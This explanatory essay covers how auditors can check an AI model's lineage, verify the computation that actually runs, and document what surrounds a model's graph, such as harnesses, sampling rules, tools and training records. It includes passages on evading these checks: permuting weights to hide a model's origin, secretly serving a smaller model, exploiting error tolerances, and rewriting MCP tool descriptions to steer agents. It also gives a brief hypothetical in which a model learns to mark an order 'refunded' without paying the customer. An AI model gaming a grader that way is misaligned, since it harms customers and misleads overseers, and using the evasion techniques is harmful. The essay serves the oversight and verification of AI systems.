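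Bin Adil and Aamir tested modelDNA, which they developed, on 13 models with documented parents. It ranked the true parent first every time and raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs. The lowest probability it gave a true parent was 0.94, and the highest it gave an unrelated model was 0.66. But the test was small. Even if the 107 pairs were independent, the absence of false alarms would be consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 2.8%. At that rate, comparing a model with all 37 base models would produce about one false match on average.

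Other methods also work well after ordinary changes to a model. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) tested descendants of three small GPT-2 models with a score that is close to 1 for related models. The average was 0.999 after quantization, 0.980 after brief fine-tuning and 0.937 after pruning, which sets some weights to zero. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) reports that its main measure of a shared base stayed above 0.998 after 8-bit and 4-bit quantization, pruning and merging. A finer measure of how closely two models are related fell at 4 bits. modelDNA also has trouble with 4-bit quantization, because the rounding changes the weights about as much as light fine-tuning does. It can still identify the parent, but not whether the file is a fine-tuned model or just a quantized copy.

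Merged models have several parents. Most merging methods take something close to a weighted average of the parents' weights, so a program can work out the proportions. If a weight is 1.1 in one parent, 0.9 in the other and 1.04 in the merged model, the mix is 70% the first parent and 30% the second. modelDNA does this with about half a million sampled weights for each kind of matrix. For Monarch-7B, whose developer had published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. But the user has to supply a list of possible parents, and the answer can be misleading if a true parent isn't on it.

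### Where lineage tests fail

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can rearrange its weights without changing what it computes. Swapping the small network's two hidden units, as in the earlier examples, turns W1 into (2, 0, 1, −1) and reduces its similarity to the original from 1 to 0.67. In a large matrix, a random rearrangement would reduce the similarity almost to zero. The swap doesn't change W1's singular values, about 2.29 and 0.87, which is why modelDNA includes them. But Bin Adil and Aamir cite attacks that have defeated supposedly robust fingerprints, and they don't claim that their tool can withstand someone willing to retrain the model.

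Changing the number of layers can also cause modelDNA to miss a match. It reported no match between SOLAR-10.7B, which has 48 layers, and the 32-layer model it was expanded from. The tool also cannot read PyTorch's older .bin files or fully unpack GPTQ and AWQ, two common 4-bit formats.

In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's outputs. The new model shares no weights with its teacher, so comparing weights can't reveal the link. *Who Built This Model?* reports a strong match between a distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model whose weights its developers started from. That comparison didn't include the teacher, DeepSeek-R1.

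Methods based on behaviour may do better here. Bin Adil and Aamir describe two such methods. REEF compares two models' internal values on the same inputs, so it needs access to values that a runtime may have removed by fusing operations. PhyloLM builds family trees from outputs alone, so it doesn't depend on the file format. Similar behaviour is ambiguous evidence, though, since two models can behave alike because their developers used much of the same training data.

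A similarity score also doesn't show which model came first. If two companies' models match, either could have copied the other, or both could have started from a third. Without typical scores for unrelated models, it can be hard to tell whether a score indicates a match at all. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight patterns in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued over the number for days before anyone compared it with the range for unrelated models, roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

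### Training data

In nearly every case, the list of training data is only the developer's claim. A developer could list three datasets, publish and sign a hash of each, and leave out a fourth. All the hashes would be correct, and an auditor couldn't recover the fourth dataset's name from the weights. If a model repeats long passages of a text, that is good evidence that it was trained on the text, but it may also have been trained on texts it doesn't repeat.

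Erfan and colleagues mention AICert, a system that uses a computer's security hardware to tie dataset hashes and training settings to the resulting model. If such a system worked reliably on large training runs, an auditor could check which files were used in training, but would still depend on the developer to explain where those files came from. For example, a developer could collect a rival model's answers and describe the file as "questions and answers written by contractors", and the hash would still be valid.

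## Can anyone show that the inspected graph is the one that runs?

Yes, this is possible for some models, but someone has to run the model again, generate a proof that takes a lot of computation, or rely on a chip maker's security. A signed file isn't enough, because a company can let an inspector read one model and then run another. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that a provider might serve a smaller or more heavily quantized model than the one it advertises. Customers would struggle to notice, since quantization leaves most answers unchanged.

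### From the graph to the chips

Suppose a company runs the small two-layer network on two GPUs. The inspector has read a graph with four nodes: MatMul, Add, ReLU and MatMul. During lowering, a compiler fuses the first three nodes. A software library then picks a GPU kernel for each remaining step, choosing among many matrix multiplication kernels according to the sizes of the matrices. Each kernel cuts the matrices into tiles, which different parts of the chip process at the same time.

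If a model is too large for one GPU, engineers also have to divide it. Tensor parallelism, a common method, splits individual matrices. Here, each GPU could hold the weights of one hidden unit. For x = (1, 2), they would compute:

```
GPU 1:   1 × ReLU(1·1 − 1·2 + 0)  =  1 × 0  =  0
GPU 2:   2 × ReLU(2·1 + 0·2 + 1)  =  2 × 3  =  6
both:    0 + 6  =  6
```

In the last step, called an all-reduce, the GPUs exchange their results and add them up. The inspector's graph has no node for this addition, and neither GPU ran all of the second MatMul. The answer is still 6, but nobody could confirm that the graph matches the running program by comparing the graph with the instructions on the chips. Most checks therefore compare values that both produce, such as the final output.

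Compilers also make smaller choices that affect these values. Valot and colleagues give the example of registers, the few storage places inside a processor. Some registers hold more digits than the model's number format. When a compiler runs out of registers, it moves a value to memory, and the value loses its extra digits. Two compilers can therefore turn the same source code into programs that give slightly different results.

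### Why the same prompt can give different numbers

Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains how this order can depend on other customers' requests, because servers process requests in batches. Suppose a kernel has to add four numbers, a, b, c and d, for one customer's request. If there are no other requests, it keeps two parts of the GPU busy by giving each part half of the sum, which gives (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch includes three more requests, both parts have enough work without splitting any sums, so the kernel calculates ((a + b) + c) + d. For the numbers 10⁸, 1, −10⁸ and 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, the total is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

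Differences in real models are usually tiny, but a single changed token can alter the rest of a long answer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of hosted models in which repeated runs with fixed settings gave task scores up to 70% apart. The order of operations can also differ between types of GPU, because they have different numbers of cores and amounts of memory, and it can change when engineers split a model over a different number of chips.

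A checker who repeats a prompt and gets a different answer therefore can't conclude that the provider cheated.

### The cost of a fixed order

One solution is to use batch-invariant kernels, which divide the work in the same way whatever the batch size. The language-model servers vLLM and SGLang both offer them. They are slow because no single way of dividing the work is efficient for both one request and a hundred. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, they increased the time for one step of text generation with a batch of 32 requests from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds, and cut the text a server could produce per second by up to 74%. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for repeatable output can force a whole batch onto the slower kernels, which reduced the server's output by 56% in its example.

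Zhao and colleagues found a faster method. Most of the fast kernels give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch, as long as the batch size is fixed. Their system, CoRun, processes each prompt on its own and then generates text in batches of exactly 256, filling any empty places with dummy tokens. With CoRun, the same generation step took 32.6 milliseconds. On three large models, including DeepSeek-V3, it produced 15% to 324% more text per second than the batch-invariant kernels.

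The researchers tested CoRun by running 32 prompts on each model, first one at a time and then in a batch of 32. The tokens and their probabilities were identical both times. The test covered at most eight tokens per prompt, but the researchers also give a mathematical argument that longer texts will match. CoRun is a poor choice for a server with few requests, because dummy tokens take up most of the batch. With only one active request, it was slower than the batch-invariant kernels once the batch had more than 64 places.

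CoRun's guarantee applies only if the hardware, software versions, number format and the way the work is divided among chips all stay the same. To repeat a provider's run exactly, an auditor would have to match all of these.

### Refereed delegation

In refereed delegation, a client gives the same job to two or more providers. If their answers match, the client accepts them. If not, a referee finds the first step where the runs diverge and repeats only that step. The client can act as referee even if it lacks the computing power to run the whole model.

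*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for models stored as ONNX graphs. The client supplies the graph, the weights and the input data. If a dispute arises, each provider records every node, including its operator, its connections, and hashes of its input and output tensors.

Suppose a graph has 1,024 nodes in a fixed order, and provider B has used a crude approximation at node 613 while provider A has followed the graph. The simplest search compares running hashes, each of which covers the outputs of all the nodes up to that point:

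```
round   compare after node   hashes    first disagreement is in
  1            512           same      513 to 1,024
  2            768           differ    513 to 768
  3            640           differ    513 to 640
  4            576           same      577 to 640
  5            608           same      609 to 640
  6            624           differ    609 to 624
  7            616           differ    609 to 616
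  8            612           same      613 to 616
  9            614           differ    613 to 614
 10            613           differ    613
```

The providers agree on everything up to node 612, so they agree on the inputs to node 613. The referee obtains these inputs, checks them against the agreed hashes, and runs only that node's operator to see whose output is right. Each round halves the range, so a graph with 1,024 nodes takes ten rounds and one with a million takes 20.

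Arun and colleagues have each provider send its whole list of hashes at once instead of using halving, because hashes are short. The list would be about 33 kilobytes for 1,024 nodes.

The referee can also handle other kinds of cheating. If B had used different weights at node 613, the two records would contain different input hashes, and the referee would check those hashes against the agreed weights. If B had left out a node, its record wouldn't match the client's graph. In a dispute about training, the referee first finds the training step at which the runs diverged. If the providers save 20 checkpoints, each has to repeat less than 6% of the training during this search.

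The method works only if honest providers get bit-for-bit identical results. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote RepOps, a library of operators that add numbers in a fixed order. A GPU can still calculate many entries of a matrix product at once, but it adds up the terms of each entry in sequence. On an Nvidia A100, inference with Llama 3.1 8B, the largest model they tested, took 98% longer with RepOps. Together, two providers would need about four times as much computing time as one ordinary run.

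RepOps supports only 32-bit numbers and one GPU per provider. Companies usually run large language models with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, often on several GPUs, so these results don't show that the method would work for their services.

The client also has to trust that at least one provider is honest. If every provider returns the same wrong answer, no dispute arises. This could happen without the providers colluding, for instance if they all rent computers from the same faulty data centre.

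### Checking within a tolerance

*TAO* instead accepts small rounding differences between runs. The model's owner publishes fingerprints of the graph and weights, along with an error limit for every operator. To set the limits, the researchers ran 50 inputs through each model on four types of GPU, recorded how far the results differed, and multiplied those differences by three.

A provider then runs the model at nearly full speed and publishes a hash that covers the input, output and settings. For a limited time, anyone with enough computing power can repeat the run and challenge the provider's result if the two results differ by more than the limits. The two sides then narrow the dispute down to one operator, much as in the example above. This took 11 to 13 rounds for graphs of about 1,000 to 5,000 operators. For one model, splitting the graph into 12 parts per round instead of two cut this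 to about three rounds.

The final check can use a mathematical limit on rounding error. In the worst case, the limit for a sum grows in proportion to the number of additions. If rounding errors are independent and partly cancel out, a limit based on the square root of that number holds with a probability of at least 99.93%:

```
u = largest relative rounding error = 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers

4,096 additions, worst case:       about 4,096 × u
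4,096 additions, probable limit:   about 4 × √4,096 × u  =  256 × u
```

In both cases, the result is multiplied by the sum of the numbers' absolute values. Even the probable limit is loose compared with the differences between real GPUs. For language models like Qwen3-8B, the measured limits were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the mathematical ones. If the output passes the mathematical check, a committee can rerun the operator and vote on whether the output is within the measured limits.

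A dishonest provider could try to exploit the tolerance by making many small changes that together alter the answer. The researchers simulated this with an attacker who knew all the limits. Up to 2.4% of attacks on Qwen3-8B changed the model's next token to the attacker's choice under the probable mathematical limits. None of 1,250 attempts succeeded under the measured limits, though a cleverer attack might. The measured limits also caused no disputes in 1,000 honest runs.

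Qwen3-8B, the largest language model tested, ran with 32-bit numbers, and the settings that *TAO* requires made it only 0.3% slower. Challengers do most of the extra computation, because they have to run the whole model before they know whether to object. The search then takes them as much computation as another 0.39 to 1.24 runs.

In practice, nobody would check every answer, so the system relies on deposits that dishonest providers lose if caught. If secretly using a smaller model saves $1 per request and carries a 5% chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed $20 to deter this. The client has to trust that someone will check often enough and that most of the committee will be honest in a dispute.

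The method accepts fused kernels and different orders of addition, but not undeclared quantization. A provider that quantizes the model has to publish the quantized version as a separate model with its own limits. New GPUs or software may need new measurements, since honest runs on them could exceed the old limits.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

The methods above require someone else to run the model, so they don't suit a company that keeps its weights secret. A zero-knowledge proof lets the company show, without revealing the weights, that it followed a stated calculation. Anyone can check the proof without trusting the company's hardware or a second provider.

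The company first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties it to specific weights without revealing them. It converts the model's numbers to integers and its operators to equations. It then runs the model, keeps every intermediate value, and proves that these values satisfy all the equations.

Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication. If the matrices are 1,024 numbers wide, each entry of the result is a sum of 1,024 products. A method called sumcheck checks the claimed sum in ten short rounds. In each round, the checker sends a random number and the company replies with a simple formula. If the company started with a false total, it would almost certainly give an inconsistent reply. Functions such as the exponentials in attention are hard to write as equations, so the company instead proves that each input-output pair appears in an agreed table.

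Generating a proof takes far longer than running the model. According to Xia and colleagues, the system zkLLM takes almost 15 minutes to prove one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over a 2,048-token prompt. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a proving time of 388 seconds for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, although checking the proof took only 2.4 seconds. Proving a whole generated text is harder. One system proved 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3 270M, both very small models.

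The proof also takes a lot of memory because it has to account for every intermediate value. Xia and colleagues report that proving one fine-tuning step for a 7-billion-weight model uses about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The computation fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the software processes one layer at a time.

The company Attestable claims to reach 53 tokens per second for the 31-billion-weight Gemma 4 on one H100. That would be about 20 times as fast per token as zkLLM, on a model more than twice as large. Xia and colleagues caution that the claim comes from a company blog post that hasn't been peer reviewed, and that reported figures for different systems aren't directly comparable.

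Researchers have tried several ways to reduce the cost:

- *NanoZK* (2026) splits the proof into one part per layer and links the parts with hashes. Different computers can work on the layers at the same time, and checking the proof for a 12-layer model takes about 22 milliseconds.
- *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof that a model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. For a 512-token test, the proof took 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million weights and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion, counting only the operators that the system covers.
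- The lightweight method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to all the intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals only those along one path through the network. Checking them takes 12.4 milliseconds, but the check can miss an error elsewhere, and it discloses some of the weights.

A valid proof applies to the integer version of the model. *ZKTorch* (2025), which describes a system for proving a wide range of models, reports that accuracy stayed at the usual level after conversion. But individual answers can change even when overall accuracy doesn't, so an inspector who has read a 16-bit graph still has to check whether the findings apply to the integer version. The equations also have to represent the intended model. George and colleagues make the same point about safety proofs, where a proof about a graph with the wrong attention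 mask can be valid but apply to a different calculation.

### Hardware attestation

Some processors can run software in a protected area that the computer's owner can't easily read or alter. When the software starts, the processor hashes it and signs the hash with a key built into the chip. The software can also hash the model file. A customer then compares both hashes with the expected ones. The key broker in OPAQUE's system relies on the same kind of evidence.

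Attestation covers every answer the software gives and works regardless of the order of additions, because nobody has to repeat the run. It can also keep the weights secret. But the customer has to trust the chip maker and the protected software, and *TAO* warns that attackers may be able to extract information through side channels, such as a chip's power use.

Xia and colleagues describe attestation as fast, whereas *TAO* mentions slowdowns caused by limited memory and computing power. That criticism applies to older processors, whose protected areas were small. Recent data-centre GPUs have their own protected mode, so large models should lose much less speed on them.

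The signed hash shows which program and file the computer loaded, but not that the program carries out the graph correctly. If the compiler has a bug that drops an operator, the hash will still match the expected value. An inspector therefore has to test or review the runtime separately.

### The four methods compared

| | Refereed delegation (Arun and colleagues) | Tolerance checks (*TAO*) | Zero-knowledge proofs (zkLLM) | Hardware attestation |
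|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the checker needs | Graph, weights, input and at least two providers | Graph, weights, input, error limits and enough power to run the model | Commitment to the weights, the answer and the proof | Signed hash and its expected value |
| What the checker trusts | At least one provider | That someone checks often enough, and sometimes a committee's majority | The cryptography and the translation into equations | The chip maker and the protected software |
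| Largest language model tested | 8 billion weights | 8 billion weights | 13 billion weights | Depends on the hardware |
| Extra cost | About four times the computing in total | 0.3% for the provider, and at least one more run for a challenger | Up to 15 minutes for a 2,048-token prompt | Depends on the hardware, usually much lower than for a proof |
| Can the weights stay secret? | No, the referee has access | Only if approved checkers see them | Yes | Yes |

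For a company that serves a secret model to millions of people, attestation is the only method that could realistically cover every answer today. If the model is small enough, the company could add zero-knowledge proofs for a few answers that an auditor selects. For open models, tolerance checks look more practical than refereed delegation because providers can keep their fast kernels.

### When a common format helps

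Attestation doesn't need a common representation, because a processor can hash any program and any file. Refereed delegation and tolerance checks need everyone to divide the computation into the same list of nodes, but the parties to a contract can agree on any such list. Arun and colleagues use ONNX, while *TAO* uses PyTorch's own graphs. A common format becomes useful when an outside referee works with many companies, because the referee can then repeat disputed steps from any framework with one set of operators.

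Even then, the graph alone isn't enough for an exact comparison. Matching every bit is SL3, the highest level on Valot and colleagues' scale, and ONNX is at about SL0. The parties also have to agree on a library such as RepOps, on hardware that follows the same arithmetic standard, and on a rule for fusion. They could treat a fused kernel as a single node, or run its operators separately during a dispute.

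Zero-knowledge systems have more to gain from a common format, because someone has to translate every operator into equations. The open-source program EZKL takes ONNX files, so its developers don't have to write a translator for each framework. But a system with broad support can still fail on large models. DeepProve, another prover, failed to run a 7-billion-weight model in every configuration that Xia and colleagues tried.

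With any of these methods, the inspector also has to confirm that the model the provider committed to is the one in the inspection report. If both used the same ONNX file, comparing hashes is enough. If the inspector read an ONNX export and the provider committed to a PyTorch graph, the hashes won't match, and someone has to show that the two graphs are equivalent.

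## What does the graph leave out of a working AI system?

An exported graph of a language model usually covers a single step, which takes a list of tokens and gives a score for every possible next token. Other software prepares the tokens, uses the scores to choose the next one, repeats the step and acts on the result. That software can greatly affect the system's performance. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for one model with two harnesses. The graph also leaves out nearly everything about how the developer trained the model. Developers could record most of the missing information in other files, but some of it doesn't exist until the system runs.

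### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer asks a shop's online assistant, "Can I still return order 1182?" The shop's harness may first pass the message to a safety filter, which is often a separate model with its own graph. The filter outputs a score, and ordinary code applies a rule to it, such as blocking any message that scores above 0.8. A router may then send the message to either a small, cheap model or a larger one. The graph of the model that answers contains neither the blocking rule nor the routing step.

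Next, the harness gathers the text the model will read, which could include the shop's standing instructions (the system prompt), a returns policy retrieved from a database, notes from the customer's earlier conversations and the new message. A chat template arranges these pieces in the layout the model learned in training, with markers to show who is speaking. Templates are small programs with loops and conditions, so the same message can reach the model with different text around it, depending, for example, on whether tools are available. In NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights* (2026), Asbjørn Olling, who works on software for running models, puts the template for Google's Gemma 4 at about 250 lines.

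The tokenizer then turns the text into numbers, and the graph runs only after that. ONNX Runtime's *Configuration reference* lists the graph's inputs and outputs. The inputs are the token numbers, a mask that marks which tokens to ignore, and the attention keys and values of earlier tokens. The outputs are the updated keys and values and a score for each possible next token, of which there are 200,064 in the reference's example model.

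The runtime has to store those keys and values between steps, because ONNX defines a finished model as a stateless function. Unless it uses random numbers, it should give the same output whenever it gets the same input. The stored values, known as the cache, can be larger than the model. With the dimensions in the example:

```
per token:        32 layers × 2 (key and value) × 8 × 128  =  65,536 numbers
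131,072 tokens:   131,072 × 65,536                         =  8.6 billion numbers
at 16 bits each:                                              17.2 gigabytes
```

The cache can also hide part of the input from an inspector. A service can calculate the keys and values for its system prompt once and reuse them for every customer. The token list that goes into the graph then starts with the customer's message, so someone who logged only those tokens would not see the system prompt, even though it affects every answer.

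A sampling rule turns the graph's scores into a choice. The simplest rule always takes the highest-scoring token. A configuration file for a Llama model on Hugging Face instead picks at random, with a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even likelier. Top-p keeps the likeliest tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 0.9 and drops the rest. The order of these two steps matters. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15:

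```
temperature first:   0.751, 0.175, 0.075   the first two exceed 0.9, so top-p drops the third
top-p first:         0.60,  0.25,  0.15    the first two reach only 0.85, so all three stay
```

In the first case, the model never produces the third token, while in the second it produces it about 7% of the time after temperature scaling. If that token would begin a harmful answer, an inspector needs to know the order.

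The harness adds the chosen token to the list and runs the graph again, until the model produces a token that means "stop". If the finished text contains a request for a tool, such as a lookup of order 1182, the harness detects the request, runs the lookup, adds the result to the text and starts over. An agent is a system that repeats this larger loop many times. Its harness determines which actions need a person's approval, what to keep in memory and when to abandon a task.

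Even the weights a system uses may differ from those in the file. An adapter is a small set of extra weights combined with a model's own. The usual kind, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, two thin matrices with a short side of 8 hold 65,536 numbers in total, about 0.4% as many as the original. A service could give each business customer a different adapter, and an inspector who read only the base model's graph would not have examined any of the resulting models.

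### What files can already carry

Much of this is missing from ONNX graphs only by convention. ONNX Runtime has an extension library that lets developers put tokenizers and other preparation steps into a graph as custom operators. Debian's *onnxruntime_extensions.md*, a copy of the library's documentation, shows a GPT-2 tokenizer as an ordinary node that takes a string and returns token numbers. The document claims that a graph could in theory represent most program code.

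A custom operation gives the inspector one more node whose code is in a separate library, as with com.example.Gate. It also means that fewer programs can read the file. According to Oracle's *Custom ONNX Runtime Operations*, Oracle supports tokenization and two later steps for models that turn text into lists of numbers for searching, but a model with any other custom operation fails on import.

GGUF stores more of what surrounds the graph, but not the graph itself. Debian's *gguf.md*, a copy of the format's specification, lists the computational graph as a future extension and gives the lack of a stable graph format as the main obstacle.

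| | Typical ONNX export of a language model | GGUF file |
|---|---|---|
| Graph | Yes | No |
| Tokenizer | Separate file, or a custom operator | Yes |
| Chat template | Separate file | Yes |
| Sampling rule | Separate file | Optional, including the order of steps |
| Cache | Names and shapes, no contents | No |
| Adapters | Merged into the weights, or separate | Separate file |
| Image and audio encoders | Separate graphs | Usually a second file |
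| Rules for reading tool requests | No | No |
| System prompt, retrieved documents, memory | No | No standard fields |
| Filters, routing between models, agent loop | No | No |

A "yes" in the table doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. The GGUF specification warns that llama.cpp may split text less accurately than a model's original tokenizer. The specification also doesn't yet include a way to tie an adapter to one exact model, which would prevent people from applying it to the wrong one. NobodyWho notes that many GGUF files leave out the order of sampling steps and rely on llama.cpp's default. In ONNX Runtime, stored sampling settings are only defaults, which the calling program can change between one token and the next.

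Tool requests are a particular problem because models format them differently. Qwen3 writes them in JSON, a common data format, while Qwen3.5 uses nested tags and Gemma 4 has its own notation. Developers of each runtime therefore rush to write new code whenever a model comes out. Olling would like model files to include a grammar from which a runtime could derive that code. Inspectors could also use the grammar to see exactly which text the harness will treat as a command.

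### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, tried OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Gap in points | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
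|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes that it selects. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and uses compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a shorter version.

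The two headline scores come from different effort levels, 62.7% from "max" and 99.9% from "high". At matched levels, the gap ranges from 36 points at "max" to 81 at "low". The effort setting hardly mattered with the adapter. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness at maximum effort.

*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) helps explain why. It describes tests of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the public games. The standard harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output.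 OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning in view, so the standard harness put them in an unfamiliar situation. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra support the same conclusion.

According to that account, the harnesses differed in what they put into the model's input. A graph performs the same operations on a list of tokens whether or not the list includes earlier reasoning, so an inspector could not have used Astra's graph to tell a system that scores 63% from one that scores 99%.

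ARC Prize changed both features together in this comparison, so it's unclear how much each contributed. Each score comes from a single run, which makes the small differences within the adapter column hard to interpret. ARC Prize also reached the model over the internet and couldn't check that the weights were identical, though there is no sign that they differed. The tests were closed games with fixed rules, in which remembering past discoveries is unusually valuable, so the gap could be much smaller for a task such as translating a letter.

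ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and the adapter to see what a model can do with the software its developer intended, so neither gives the "true" score. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% from the adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness. The article also mentions an Nvidia harness that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, so the effect isn't limited to OpenAI's models.

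### Training

Different training histories can end in the same weights, as noted earlier, and a model with a single weight shows how. Training starts it at 0, and each example moves it halfway towards a target:

```
targets 8, 4:   0 → 4 → 4
targets 4, 6:   0 → 2 → 4
target 8:       0 → 4
targets 4, 8:   0 → 2 → 5
```

Someone who sees a final weight of 4 can't tell which of the first three histories produced it, or even how many examples there were. The first and last histories use the same data in a different order and end with different weights, so order affects the result, but the final weight doesn't show what the order was. A large model can repeat some passages from its training data, which reveals part of the data but not the full list or the order.

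The objective is the quantity that training is meant to improve, such as how well the model predicts the next token. Exporters normally drop this calculation because it isn't needed to run a finished model, although ONNX's optional training field could hold it. The weights alone don't reveal the objective, because different objectives can produce the same weights. For example, training that penalises the distance between a weight and 4 and training that penalises the square of that distance would both finish with a weight of 4.

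In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks in an environment, such as a copy of the shop's website, and a program called a grader scores the results. The environment and the grader are ordinary software outside the graph. If the grader checked only whether the order page showed the word "refunded", the model might have learned to edit the page without paying the customer. Any such habit would be encoded in the weights, and an auditor who could read the grader's code would know to look for it.

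The graph contains even less information about human feedback. Developers often ask people to choose between pairs of answers, train a second network to predict their choices, and use its scores as the training objective. That second network has its own graph, which the developer doesn't need to release. The instructions given to the people who compared the answers are in a separate document, which is the easiest place to check whether the instructions favoured confident answers over cautious ones.

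Discarded training runs don't show up in the published weights, but they can change what a test result means. Suppose an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing a safety test by luck. If a developer trains 20 unsafe models independently, the chance that at least one passes and can be published is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. An auditor can't tell from the published file whether the developer trained one model or 20, so the auditor needs a list of the runs.

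Developers could archive the training data and its order, the objective, the environments and graders, the rating instructions and a log of every run, since all of these existed before the model's release. GGUF has standard fields for links to datasets and parent models, but a link doesn't record how the developer used the dataset.

### Bills of materials for agents

Ordinary bills of materials for AI mostly describe a model and its ingredients. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes an Agent Bill of Materials that would cover the system around the model too. For the shop's assistant, part of one might look like this, with invented hashes:

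```
model            name, version, hash of the weights         4c1e...
system prompt    hash at the moment the system loads it     b820...
memory           hash of the starting contents (optional)   07fd...
packages         names and versions
tool servers     shop-orders, shop-refunds
```

This would let an auditor notice that the shop had changed its system prompt since the last inspection, but the auditor would also need the text to read the instructions. Many system prompts include the current date, which would change the hash every day, so it would be better to hash the prompt with the date left blank. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that a useful bill should also state how the harness manages context, including whether it keeps earlier reasoning. The proposal is a conceptual specification, and there is no evidence yet about how well it works in practice.

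Tool servers are the hardest entry to define precisely. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) credits MCP with the same M+N saving for models and tools that compilers get from an intermediate representation. MCP standardises how a model and a tool communicate, but not what the tool does. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) explains that the harness requests each server's list of tools after connecting. The list gives each tool's name, plain-language description and input format.

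The model reads those descriptions, so a server's owner can influence an agent by rewriting one. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) therefore argues that a bill should record the authority a tool presents to the agent as well as which software is installed. It proposes a format that covers the descriptions, the riskiest inputs, where data enters and leaves, and any approval steps. For the refund tool, the risky input would be the amount, and the approval step might be a human check on refunds above £100.

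Such a bill describes the server as it was when the bill was written, and the server's list of tools may change later. The harness could refuse any tool whose description no longer matches the bill. This would guard against changes to the description but not to the tool's behaviour, because the tool's code runs on someone else's computer and can change while the description stays the same.

Other schemes concern what a developer publishes. The Model Openness Framework, which a group at the Linux Foundation proposed in 2024, sorts model releases into three classes. For the most demanding class, a developer must release training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and logs, which would fill many of the gaps in the training record. But the framework covers only the release, and a company's live service may add prompts, filters and tools that were not part of it.

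OpenMDW, a related licence, covers a model's architecture, weights, data, documentation and other materials. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026), a post on the project's blog, counts 48 groups of releases that use it, 30 of them from Nvidia. The licence applies to whatever the developer chooses to release, so its presence does not show that a release is complete. The count also found that the listing for one model, OpenSeek-Small-v1, had at times named a different licence from the one in the model's files. If a field as simple as the licence can be wrong, auditors should expect mistakes in descriptions of prompts and tools.

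### What exists only while the system runs

Better files could include the tokenizer, template, sampling rule, adapters, filters and agent loop code. They would still lack information that arises later, such as the customer's next message, the orders database's reply and the notes the assistant saves over the next month. A returns policy can also change after the inspection but before a customer asks a question.

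Agents can also write new software as they work. ARC Prize ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it execute its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and predict where patrols would move. Nobody could have listed these programs beforehand, because Astra wrote them in response to what it encountered in the game.

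A description written in advance can still set limits, for example that the assistant may use only two tool servers and may not refund more than £100 by itself. An auditor can check those limits in the harness's code. To find out what happened within them, the auditor needs a log of each run, with the retrieved text, tool results, memory changes and the random seed used for sampling. Outsiders can't always make a complete log. ARC Prize publishes replays of the games that models play, but in the Provider Adapter runs, OpenAI kept the reasoning that Astra carried from one move to the next.

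## Would developers provide it, and could auditors use it?

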